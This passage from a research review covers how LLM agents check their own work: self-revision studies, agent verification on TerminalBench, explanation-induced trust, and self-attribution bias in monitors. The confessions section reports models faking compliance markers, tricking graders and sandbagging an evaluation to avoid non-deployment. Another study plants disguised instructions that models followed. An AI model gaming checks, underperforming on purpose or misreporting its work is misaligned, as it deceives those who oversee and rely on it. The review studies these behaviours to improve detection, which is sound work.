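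Zhu, Xu and colleagues then examined 100 questions that the model trained on rationales got wrong and the other model got right. In 57 cases the rationale was illogical, in 18 it missed the point, and in 23 it did little more than repeat the question. Only 2 answers contradicted their rationale. In one question, Jeffrey stays up later than Hunter because one of them wakes up late, and the model had to choose which one. It wrote that Jeffrey stays up "because the other person wakes up late" and answered Hunter. The answer matches the rationale, so checking that the two agree would not have caught the mistake.

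### Confidence and ratings as predictors

A model's stated confidence can be almost useless for judging whether its citation is right. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested models on Saudi data protection law and its European counterpart, the GDPR. The models stated a confidence of at least 0.8 for 91.1 percent of their fabricated citations. Confidence that high could therefore be at most about 1.1 times (1/0.911) as common among correct citations as among fabricated ones. On Saudi questions that had an answer, 40 percent of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one. Checking that the cited article exists would often miss these errors, because the article is real.

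Asking another model to rate the explanation may not help unless that model is asked about the outcome. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested explanations of denied requests. Suppose an airline denies a refund because the form is incomplete and the deadline has passed. An explanation that mentions only the form gives a true reason, but a customer who completes the form still won't get the refund.

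When asked whether the reasons were correct, three model judges rated 84 to 89 percent of explanations at least 4 out of 5. These ratings barely separated advice that worked from advice that didn't (AUROC of 0.56 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance). When the judges were asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna reached an AUROC of 0.97 and Gemma 4 31B reached 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67. The test used advice rather than answers, but a judge asked to rate an agent's explanation could similarly give it a high score when the answer is wrong.

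Neither SmartSnap's published results nor SAURON's show how well an agent's citations of its own record predict that its answer is right.

### What explanations do to readers' trust

People often have to judge answers they can't check themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to hard math, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. Five groups of 25 people saw different kinds of explanation.

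Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight factual claims with an AI's verdict on each. Again, half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or ask for more research. Everyone could open two evidence documents beside the claim. One group also received an explanation of the verdict, and another an explanation of the AI's uncertainty.

The table shows how often readers accepted right and wrong answers. The likelihood ratio measures how much we learn about whether an answer is right from knowing that a reader accepted it.

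| What readers received | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palod: answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.1 |
| Palod: full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.4 |
| Palod: summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.3 |
| Palod: argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.3 |
| Palod: arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.4 |
| Warren: verdict and evidence | 72.8% | 35.5% | 2.1 |
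| Warren: with explanation of verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 1.9 |
| Warren: with explanation of uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 2.2 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of both. The paper concludes that both formats make people accept more answers whether or not they are right, but its figures support this only for one-sided arguments. Only arguments for and against both raised acceptance of right answers and clearly lowered acceptance of wrong ones. But each figure comes from about 100 judgments, so a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be chance.

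Readers also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found 83 percent of the one-sided arguments helpful, compared with 56.5 percent of the full reasoning, even though a different model had written the arguments afterwards without access to how DeepSeek-R1 had reached its answers. Readers' ratings of the one-sided arguments barely depended on whether the answer was right. The published figures imply that readers were only 1.02 times as likely to find such an argument helpful when the answer was right as when it was wrong, compared with 1.2 times for the full reasoning.

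Warren and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations on which verdicts people used. They suggest that having the evidence at hand kept people from relying too much on a persuasive explanation. That is plausible, but the experiment can't test it because every group had the evidence. The higher ratios don't show it either, because a claim about windmills is easier to judge than a hard physics problem.

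Explanations did reduce how much people read. Without one, 83 percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those who received an explanation. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which includes this experiment, reports that participants accepted 50 percent of verdicts when they used the evidence and 64 percent when they didn't. Reading may have made them more careful, or they may have turned to the documents when they already had doubts.

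Other experiments found that explanations increased trust more generally. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checking AI answers against a document relied on the AI more when they also had a model-written explanation, and missed errors as a result. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike, while checkable sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), written explanations of charts about an AI's decisions raised both people's trust and their sense that they understood the decision. A rise in trust is an improvement only if it is larger for right answers than for wrong ones.

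*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, but five citations didn't increase trust any further. People trusted answers with random citations less, so at least some of them noticed when a citation didn't fit.

### When every answer sounds good

Explanations can become weaker evidence that an answer is correct even as their quality improves. In the earlier invented set of 75 right and 25 wrong agent runs, a fluent rationale had a likelihood ratio of 1.25. If a better model wrote fluent rationales for all 75 right runs and 24 of the 25 wrong ones, the ratio would fall to 1.04. A clumsy rationale would then always indicate an error, but only one of the 25 wrong runs would have one.

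A person who describes every step of a repair in detail has probably done the repair, because inventing a convincing account takes effort and knowledge. A language model can write a convincing account as easily for work it hasn't done as for work it has.

Training on people's preferences between answers can make the problem worse. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* that correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors of which rationale people preferred. They define plausibility as whether a rationale sounds right "regardless of truth", so a model trained on such preferences may be rewarded for convincing explanations of wrong answers.

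Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, looked for this effect in two small models at successive stages of training. Three other models judged whether each answer was right, first from the answer alone and then with its justification. The wrong answers that the judges had accepted without a justification are the most revealing. On grade-school math problems, justifications from Tulu 3.1, one of the small models, led the judges to reject 71.7 percent of these answers before Tulu's preference training, but only 60.2 percent after it.

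Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to write justifications that were less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Zhu, Truong and colleagues suggest that fluent writing hides signs of a mistake. The more accurate models may also have stopped making obvious mistakes, leaving only ones that are hard to spot in any writing style.

Another of their tests separates these explanations better, because a model rewrote the justifications to be more structured, more professional or simpler while keeping the same answers. On grade-school math, all three styles made the judges 1.5 to 8 percentage points worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. On harder math and factual questions, the effects were small or inconsistent. Writing style can therefore hide errors, but it probably doesn't explain the whole trend.

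The justifications did not clearly help human readers either. Nineteen students judged whether answers to competition math problems were correct. They were right 83.6 percent of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9 percent when they also saw a justification, a difference that could be due to chance.

Adding new information worked better than changing the style. For math, having a model point out where each justification disagreed with other attempts at the same question improved the judges' accuracy by 2.4 to 8.3 points. For factual questions, comparing attempts did not reliably help, but having a stronger model check each claim and mark the errors improved accuracy by 2.6 to 8.6 points.

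## How often does an agent catch its own mistakes, and can training help?

Readers can struggle to spot a wrong answer, but the model that produced it might find the mistake first. In 2023 several papers reported that models improved their answers by reviewing and revising them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced much of this improvement to help that a model would not normally have. Some of the earlier experiments compared each answer with the correct one and stopped revising once the two matched, so a revision could never spoil a right answer.

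With that safeguard, GPT-3.5's score on grade-school math problems rose from 75.9 to 84.3 percent. When Huang and colleagues let the model decide whether to change its answer, the score fell to 74.7 percent after two rounds of review. GPT-4's score fell from 95.5 to 89.0 percent. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's score fell from 75.8 to 41.8 percent, probably because being asked to review its answer pushed it towards one of the other plausible options.

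Another reported gain from revision came from a poor first prompt. In a writing task, the model had received fuller instructions for revising than for its first answer. After Huang and colleagues moved those instructions into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8 percent, and revision lowered the score to 75.1 percent.

### When a second look helps

These models are now old, but unaided revision still has mixed results. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 models with publicly available weights on reading comprehension, grade-school math and causal inference. Revision can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one, and its overall effect depends on how many of each there are:

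change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate

Here A is the share of first answers that are right. The recovery rate is the share of wrong first answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right first answers that revision makes wrong.

Whether revision helps depends heavily on how many of a model's first answers are right. Llama 3.1 8B on math and Llama 3.1 70B on reading comprehension both corrected 35 percent of their wrong answers. The 8B model changed 19.1 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with only 5.4 percent for the 70B model. Yet revision raised the 8B model's accuracy by 25.5 points and lowered the 70B model's by 1.1, because the 8B model had started with 17.4 percent of its answers right and the 70B model with 89.3 percent. At the 70B model's rates, revision raises accuracy only if fewer than about 87 percent of the first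 answers are right.

The smaller model's starting score is far below its usual score on these problems, so a poor first prompt may explain part of its large gain. Huang and colleagues had described this problem.

Always accepting the revised answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of 28 on reading comprehension. All five review prompts tested in a separate comparison on the same reading questions lowered average accuracy. The neutral prompt lowered it least, and prompts that pressed the model to change its answer lowered it more.

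Zhang also trained simple classifiers to predict, from the first answer alone, whether a revision was worth making. For Qwen2.5-7B on reading comprehension, always revising lowered accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 percent, while using the classifier to choose when to revise raised it to 86.0 percent. But for another model on causal inference, always revising raised accuracy from 56.1 to 83.7 percent, and the classifier produced no gain. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records don't establish that every classifier was tested on questions it had not been tuned on.

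The kind of task also matters. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on satisfiability puzzles, in which a model has to set variables to true or false so that a logical formula holds. A solution is hard to find but easy to check by going through the formula clause by clause. All five models improved when they revised their answers. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6 to 93.6 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97 to 100. Revision changed a right answer to a wrong one in at most 2.1 percent of puzzles.

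On harder reasoning and knowledge questions, it did so in up to 13.25 percent of cases. In some of these tests, revising looks much like guessing again. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 11 percent correctly at first and 13.5 percent after revising. But it kept fewer than a quarter of its original correct answers, and most of its final correct answers were new.

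Stav and colleagues also had two models rate how easy it is to check answers to various reasoning tasks. Revision tended to help more on tasks rated easier to check (a correlation of 0.65). An agent may have an advantage because it can often run a test instead of rereading its answer.

### Grading the first complete solution

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how well such tests work for terminal agents, which act by typing commands into a computer. Ten models attempted each of the 89 tasks in TerminalBench 2.1 three times, using the same simple scaffold, which didn't tell them to check their work.

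An agent's final score doesn't show how good its checks were. An agent that fails a task may have missed an error, or it may have found the error and been unable to fix it. Luo and colleagues therefore had three language models read each record and find the first point where the agent had a complete solution it could have submitted. The researchers replayed the recorded commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official grader on the result. The three models also classified the agent's next round of checks by whether it exposed an error, found none or gave no usable result.

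In one task, the agent had to finish a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a language in which a program checks each step. Its first complete proof was wrong, as the replay confirmed. The agent ran the checking program, which rejected a step. It replaced that step and ran the program again, and the new proof passed.

The replay worked in 98 percent of the runs where the researchers tried it. The labels are less certain. On 20 runs that people had reviewed, the three models matched 77 to 87 percent of the human labels. The models also had to agree on where the first complete solution appeared, and all three chose exactly the same point in only 74 percent of runs.

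Agents checked 99.53 percent of their complete solutions, but a check could be any attempt to get outside evidence, even listing a directory to see whether a file exists. The checks exposed an error in 61.43 percent of wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49.36 percent of the exposed errors.

The detection rate may overstate how often agents notice their own errors. Under the labeling instructions, an error counts as exposed if the output visibly contradicts the task, even if the agent doesn't notice at first. The agent in the refund case, which had the payment system's rejection in its record and still reported a refund, would count as having detected the error. Some of the unrepaired errors may be like this.

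Agents seem to notice explicit errors more often than plausible wrong values. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers tampered with the results of agents' tools. The agents flagged an explicit error in 91 percent of trials but a plausible wrong value in 59 percent. By that measure, an agent would be more likely to notice that a refund had failed than that the customer had received the wrong amount.

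### What a passed check is worth

On average, 31.9 percent of the first complete solutions were right. Right solutions passed the agent's own checks 90.25 percent of the time. Wrong ones passed about 38.6 percent of the time, which is the share whose errors the checks did not expose. (The true figure is very slightly lower, because a few checks gave no usable result.) The likelihood ratio of a pass is therefore:

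90.25 / 38.6 ≈ 2.3

Before it is checked, a solution has a 31.9 percent chance of being right, or odds of 0.47. A pass raises the odds to about 1.1, or a 52 percent chance. Luo and colleagues measured 51.52 percent directly.

A failed check is much better evidence. Checks exposed an error in 61.43 percent of wrong solutions and raised a false alarm on at most 9.75 percent of right ones, a likelihood ratio of about 6.3. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.65 percent of the time. That figure is high partly because two in three solutions were wrong to begin with.

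These averages cover ten models that differ widely. The table shows six of them, with likelihood ratios calculated from the published rates.

| Model | First solution right | Wrong solutions detected | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Right after a pass | Detected errors repaired | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 3.1 | 29.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3% | 66.0% | 2.6 | 42.2% | 32.7% | 46.4% |
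| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 1.8 | 55.8% | 67.9% | 77.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 2.0 | 62.8% | 75.7% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 2.1 | 67.3% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 1.8 | 64.2% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| Average of all ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 2.3 | 51.5% | 49.4% | 57.3% |

The stronger models caught a smaller share of their own mistakes. GPT-5.5 missed half of its own, while Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest model, missed fewer than a third. This may be because a strong model's remaining mistakes are harder to find. A pass from GPT-5.5 is still more trustworthy than one from Qwen3.5-9B, because many more of GPT-5.5's solutions are right.

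The 52 percent figure covers only the first round of checks on an agent's first complete solution. Agents often kept working afterwards, so it is not the chance that their finished work is right. Accuracy rose by 25.4 points on average between the first complete solution and the final one, and by at least 14.6 points for every model. This gain is large, especially compared with the losses that Huang and colleagues found when models had nothing to test their answers against.

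The published rates imply that fixing errors exposed in the first round accounts for about 18.5 of the 25.4 points. Most of the rest must have come from wrong solutions that had passed that round. The agents may have changed these solutions later for some other reason or found the errors in later checks, or the labeling models may have called some solutions complete while the agent was still building them. Wrong solutions that had passed account for nearly half of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 36.5-point gain.

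Models that repaired more of their detected errors also had higher final accuracy, with a correlation of 0.98. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that recovery is important. But a model that is good at solving tasks is probably also good at fixing failed attempts, so we can't tell from the correlation how much improving repair alone would raise accuracy.

### Learning from a stronger model's repairs

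Luo and colleagues then tried to teach weaker models to check and repair their own work. The usual method is to have a stronger model (the teacher) complete whole tasks and train the weaker one (the student) to imitate it. But the student learns to check only the teacher's solutions, which probably contain different mistakes from its own.

In student-conditioned verification distillation (SCVD), the student worked on a task until it had a complete solution. The teacher, GLM-5.2, then took over in the same environment, with an instruction to check the solution, fix any defect and check again. The researchers kept the runs that passed the official grader and deleted the instruction from them. They then trained the student to reproduce only the teacher's part of each run, with the student's own part as context. Each student learned from about 7,500 such runs.

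The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on the first attempt, averaged over three runs. SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from real software projects, tests whether the training carries over to a different kind of work.

| Student | TerminalBench: untrained | Full demonstrations | SCVD | SWE-bench: untrained | Full demonstrations | SCVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6 | 27.7 | 36.3 | 62.0 | 36.1 | 59.8 |
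| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 64.1 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2 | 45.3 | 49.8 | 65.7 | 53.5 | 70.0 |

SCVD raised TerminalBench scores by 9.74 to 16.85 points over the untrained models. Training on full demonstrations of the same tasks helped less and sharply lowered scores on SWE-bench, where the smallest model lost nearly 26 points.

The researchers also tested whether it matters whose solution the teacher takes over, by training Qwen3.5-9B on runs that different models had started. It completed 33.3 percent of tasks after training on runs it had started itself and 29.2 percent after training on runs the teacher had started. The gap fits their explanation, but it is only about twice the typical variation between runs.

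Better checking can't account for all of the improvement. On average, 5.5 points came from the students' first complete solutions, before any checking began. The work after that added another 7.2 points. Fewer than 2 percent of runs went from a right solution to a wrong one, so the students had not learned to make needless repairs.

Those 7.2 points combine detection with repair, so they don't show whether the students got better at finding their mistakes. The earlier measurements suggest that repair improved more, because the students had much more to learn from GLM-5.2 about repair. GLM-5.2 repaired 76 percent of the errors it detected, while the three untrained students repaired only 24 to 33 percent of those they detected. GLM-5.2 caught only 54 percent of its own wrong solutions, and the untrained students caught 66 to 72 percent of theirs, although detection rates for different models'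 mistakes are hard to compare.

The researchers also kept only successful runs for training, which could matter to users because the students' training data had no examples of an agent reporting that it couldn't fix a problem.

### Training a model to judge its own answers

Being good at solving problems doesn't make a model equally good at testing solutions. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) asked 15 models to write engineering simulations and, separately, to write tests for them. A test succeeded if it accepted a correct program and rejected deliberately faulty ones. The model best at writing simulations got 87.1 percent of them right, but only 49.9 percent of its tests succeeded. The best tester, a different model, reached 82.6 percent.

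*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how training affects these two abilities. The researchers trained two copies of each of three small Qwen models on math problems, rewarding one copy for solving a problem and the other for correctly judging whether one of its own solutions was right. They then tested all the models on how well they judged another model's solutions and how many problems they solved. The table gives the results as percentages.

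| Model | Verdicts right before training | After training to solve | After training to judge | Problems solved after training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 20.2 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 38.9 | 38.4 |

Models trained only to judge answers solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and wrote much less, with the 7B model writing about a quarter as much text. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave slightly better results than either kind alone, and the 7B model trained this way solved 40.3 percent of the problems.

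Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model to solve problems doesn't bring a matching improvement in verification. That holds for the two smaller models, but the 7B model gained 4.4 points in verification from this training, nearly as much as the 5.0 it gained from learning to judge. Larger models might show no gap between the two kinds of training.

This is better evidence of improved checking than a final score would be, because the researchers measured the verdicts directly. But the share of correct verdicts combines the wrong solutions a model catches with the right ones it accepts. In a practical test, the smallest model answered each of 500 math problems several times, and the researchers compared a simple vote among the answers with a vote that also counted the model's own verdicts on them. Counting the verdicts raised accuracy modestly, from 55.2 to 56.4 percent, for the version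 trained to judge, but lowered it from 54.2 to 53.0 percent for the version trained to solve.

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes another method, which first trains a model to choose better reasoning steps, then to check and correct them. It reports that its models corrected themselves more often and more effectively.

### When better calibration means fewer warnings

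Chen and colleagues' models judged solutions without running anything. In *Closing the Reflection Gap*, Zhu (2026) trained small models that answer questions by querying a database. Once the model has a query's result, it outputs 1 if it judges its answer to be right and 0 if not.

Ordinary training rewards only the answer, so, like SmartSnap's reward, it gives the model no reason to admit failure. Zhu argues that such training even discourages honest warnings, because they appear in failed runs and the training makes everything in a failed run less likely. The remedy is a small bonus:

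reward = r + α × [verdict = r]

Here r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the bracket is 1 when the verdict matches. The weight α is 0.1 for the first two-thirds of training and 0 after that, so that the last third can focus on improving the answers.

The bonus made a 7B model that could query the database several times more reliable when it flagged an answer as wrong. The share of those flagged answers that were actually right fell from 44.4 to 7.7 percent. Among the answers the model called right, the share that were wrong hardly changed, from 22.8 to 22.4 percent. Its accuracy rose slightly, from 75.1 to 76.5 percent.

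The published averages suggest that the model trained with the bonus flagged fewer correct answers as wrong mainly because it rarely flagged any answers at all. They imply that it flagged fewer than 2 percent of its answers, compared with between 6 and 7 percent after ordinary training. The share of its wrong answers that it flagged also fell, from about 15 to about 6 percent.

The bonus encourages this. If three-quarters of a model's answers are right, it can get the bonus three-quarters of the time by always giving a verdict of 1. To maximize the bonus, it should flag an answer only when it thinks the answer is more likely wrong than right. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model that approved everything would earn only half the reward. Zhu's better-calibrated model could be the worse choice for an airline that would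 rather look into a few good refunds than miss a failed one.

### Rewarding evidence and diagnosis

A bare verdict also doesn't show the agent what to fix. Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) trained SEVA, a small model that explains its verdicts. It is a separate verifier that compares a claim with a source, much like SAURON's faithfulness checker. It pairs phrases in the claim with phrases in the source, reasons through them step by step, and gives a verdict with a confidence level. If it rejects the claim, it also names the type of error and suggests a correction.

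One claim was that 60 percent of participants had "significantly improved", but the source mentioned only improvement. SEVA flagged "significantly" as unsupported, classed the error as inflated scope and suggested deleting the word.

The reward has separate terms for these parts:

R = 0.10 R_format + 0.30 R_evidence + 0.30 R_reasoning + 0.15 R_verdict + 0.15 R_diagnosis + R_confidence

The last term adds up to 0.15 for confidence in a right verdict and subtracts up to 0.10 for confidence in a wrong one. When Yuan and colleagues rewarded only the verdict, training brought no improvement. With the full reward, SEVA's F1 on a set of 1,590 claims rose from 64.9 to 69.0 percent, close to the 69.8 of GPT-4o-mini, a much older general-purpose model. Another verifier scored 81.2. It gives only a verdict, has 7 billion parameters to SEVA's 3 billion, and was trained on far more examples.

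SEVA's evidence score rose from 0.917 to 0.997, but the scoring rules in the paper's appendix check only the form of the evidence. An item of evidence earns full marks if it has a valid label and contains a phrase attributed to the claim and one attributed to the source, both of a reasonable length. The rules don't check whether the phrases appear in those texts or bear on each other. A reasoning step needs an explanation of at least ten characters. A diagnosis of a false claim needs a suggestion of at least ten characters and one of the six permitted error types, even if it is the wrong one.

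A well-formed response with the wrong verdict therefore earns about 0.63, while one with the right verdict but poorly formed reasoning earns only about 0.28. SAURON at least fetches each cited source before it accepts a claim, and SEVA's training would be more convincing if its reward included the same check.

The final verdicts did improve, since F1 depends on the correct labels and not on the form of the evidence. But SEVA now rejects too many claims, with 35.9 percent false positives on the main test set. Yuan and colleagues think this is because rejecting a claim gives the model more ways to earn reward, through both an error type and a correction. Some of its better detection may come from simply rejecting more claims.

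The researchers also tried to improve a larger version by repeatedly training it on examples of the error types it was worst at finding. After four rounds, it scored 14.9 points higher on one benchmark and 12.4 points lower on another. It had become better at finding some kinds of error and worse at finding others, which a single average would not have shown.

### Confessing in a separate report

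The methods above are meant to make models better at finding mistakes, but a model may also know about a mistake and not mention it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to change that by training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer.

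In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model couldn't count reliably, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to make the letter look correct. It then wrote in its confession that the sentences did not have the required lengths.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the model wouldn't also learn to deceive the second judge. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50 percent chance of tricking the grader, so trying to trick the grader earns more reward on average. But once it has cheated, it can easily prove that it did by pointing to the trick. If the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time, confessing earns more reward than lying again.

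In an experiment that supports this, researchers trained a model on counting tasks like the letter, with a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge about its answers, but its confessions became more honest, and by the end it admitted nearly every failure.

On average across OpenAI's tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4 percent of cases. OpenAI counts all cases in this rate, including those where the model did nothing wrong. The model would have concealed about one violation in eleven if it broke its instructions in half of the cases, and nearly half of its violations if it broke them in a tenth. The tests were designed to provoke bad behavior, so one in eleven is probably closer, but the rate can't simply be applied to ordinary work.

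Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, it was more likely after training to say outright that it had failed to meet an objective, whereas before it had more often said it was unsure. However, the confessions seemed to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance, in which the model read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 percent. It often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit.

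Confessions help a model report mistakes it knows about more than they help it find others. OpenAI found that nearly all the missed confessions came from real confusion, either because an instruction was ambiguous or because the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. An agent trained this way might well admit that it had never checked whether a refund went through. But if the payment system had wrongly reported success, the agent wouldn't know that anything had gone wrong.

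## Why do models miss their own errors, and does a second model help?

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also covers 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In most of them, the record already contained evidence that would have stopped the failure, but no agent used it. An agent might overlook such evidence because it judges its own work too leniently, or because it repeats its original mistake when checking. It might also detect the error internally but not write it down. The cause matters because a new conversation might make an agent less lenient but wouldn't stop it from repeating a misunderstanding.

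### Going easy on its own work

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge an action differently when it appears to be their own. In the baseline, the user presented the action in a new conversation and the model rated it. In a second condition, the action was in the model's previous message, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model produced the action and rated it in a single response.

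In the study, ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the correctness of fixes for real software bugs and the risk of other code. The researchers obtained the risky code by planting comments in the software, disguised as instructions from its maintainers, and keeping the cases where a model had followed them. The models also rated the risk of actions on a computer, such as responding to a phishing email or forwarding confidential documents.

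GPT-5 was best at telling its working bug fixes from its failing ones when it rated them in a new conversation. Its AUROC was 0.99 there, 0.92 when the fix was in its previous message, and 0.89 when it rated the fix in the same response that contained it. At 0.89, it ranks the failing fix above the working one in about 11 of 100 pairs, compared with 1 in 100 at 0.99. It did worse in the same conversation because its ratings rose more for failing fixes than for working ones.

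The effect was sometimes much larger. In one setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were 5 to 10 times less common.

Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. Its average rating on a ten-point scale usually stayed within half a point, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer didn't consistently help either. The bias seems to come from having the model's own message in the conversation, but the study doesn't establish why that matters.

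A developer could easily miss this problem, because the obvious way to test a monitor is on a fixed set of examples produced by others. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's bug fixes, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the researchers placed the fixes in Sonnet's own previous message. A developer who saw that result might let the model review its work in the same conversation, where it would do worse on fixes it had written itself. The 0.99 and the lower figures come from different models, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of authorship. But when Khullar and colleagues compared many pairs of models, ratings rose most where a model judged its own code. The bias also appeared in some of the prepared computer-use situations, so testing on examples produced by others doesn't always hide it.

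*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a similar pattern in error correction. Models often fixed an error in a user's message but not the identical error in their own output. The paper calls this shortfall a blind spot and reports a rate of 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives an average of 64.5 percent for fourteen open models, and reports that adding the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent. The word adds no information about the problem, so most of these models must already have been able to find the error.

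If the conversation makes models miss errors, starting a new one should help, but the gain may be small. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts. A review in a new session scored an F1 of 28.6 percent, compared with 21.7 percent for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1 percent, and the 1.5-point difference could easily be chance. The test may also understate how lenient models are towards their own errors, because the model had not made the planted ones.

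### Making the same mistake again

A model that approves its own wrong answer may not be favoring itself, because if it can't solve the problem, it might approve the same answer from anyone. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by comparing how a judge votes on its own answers with how it votes on another model's. Only 51 percent of the examples that earlier studies counted as self-preference remained statistically significant. This objection doesn't apply to the drop in GPT-5's ratings, because the same model was rating its own fixes each time.

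In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied six small models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers in a new conversation, without being told which model had written them. All six were still more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. For example, with odds in that range, a model that accepted 60 percent of other models' errors would accept between 78 and 93 percent of its own.

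The models may have recognized their own style, but a simpler explanation is that a new conversation hides the earlier answer without making the model any better at reading the image. When the models answered the question again without seeing their first answer, they gave the same wrong answer, or one compatible with it, in 79 percent of cases. When Jin and colleagues used the models' verdicts to guide five rounds of revision, the models corrected only 1.5 to 5.9 percent of their wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

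MirageCheck, a method that asks the model a narrower question, worked better. The model first answers again without seeing its original answer. If the two answers differ, it works out which visible detail would decide between them, then looks for that detail with both answers hidden. This lowered the rate at which models accepted wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that judged the question afresh. However, the method depends on the two answers differing, and most second answers matched the first.

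One might still prefer a model whose judgments as a checker match its intentions as an author. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured this for ten models on 491 concepts. In one of their tests, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" becomes the right answer, and then has to answer the new question. Because some agreement happens by chance, they adjusted the scores:

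adjusted consistency = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 is therefore chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On this test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 only 0.13.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then looked at medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. More consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after adjusting for each model's score on medical exam questions, as one would expect if a consistent model applies the same misunderstanding when it writes and when it checks. The fitted odds of a mistake rose by about 25 percent for every 0.2 increase in consistency.

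The evidence is indirect, however. The pattern appeared only when comparing the ten models with each other. Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept. Much of the pattern also came from a single test involving answers with incomplete reasons. The paper acknowledges that a model that answers yes to almost everything would look consistent even if it didn't apply concepts the same way each time.

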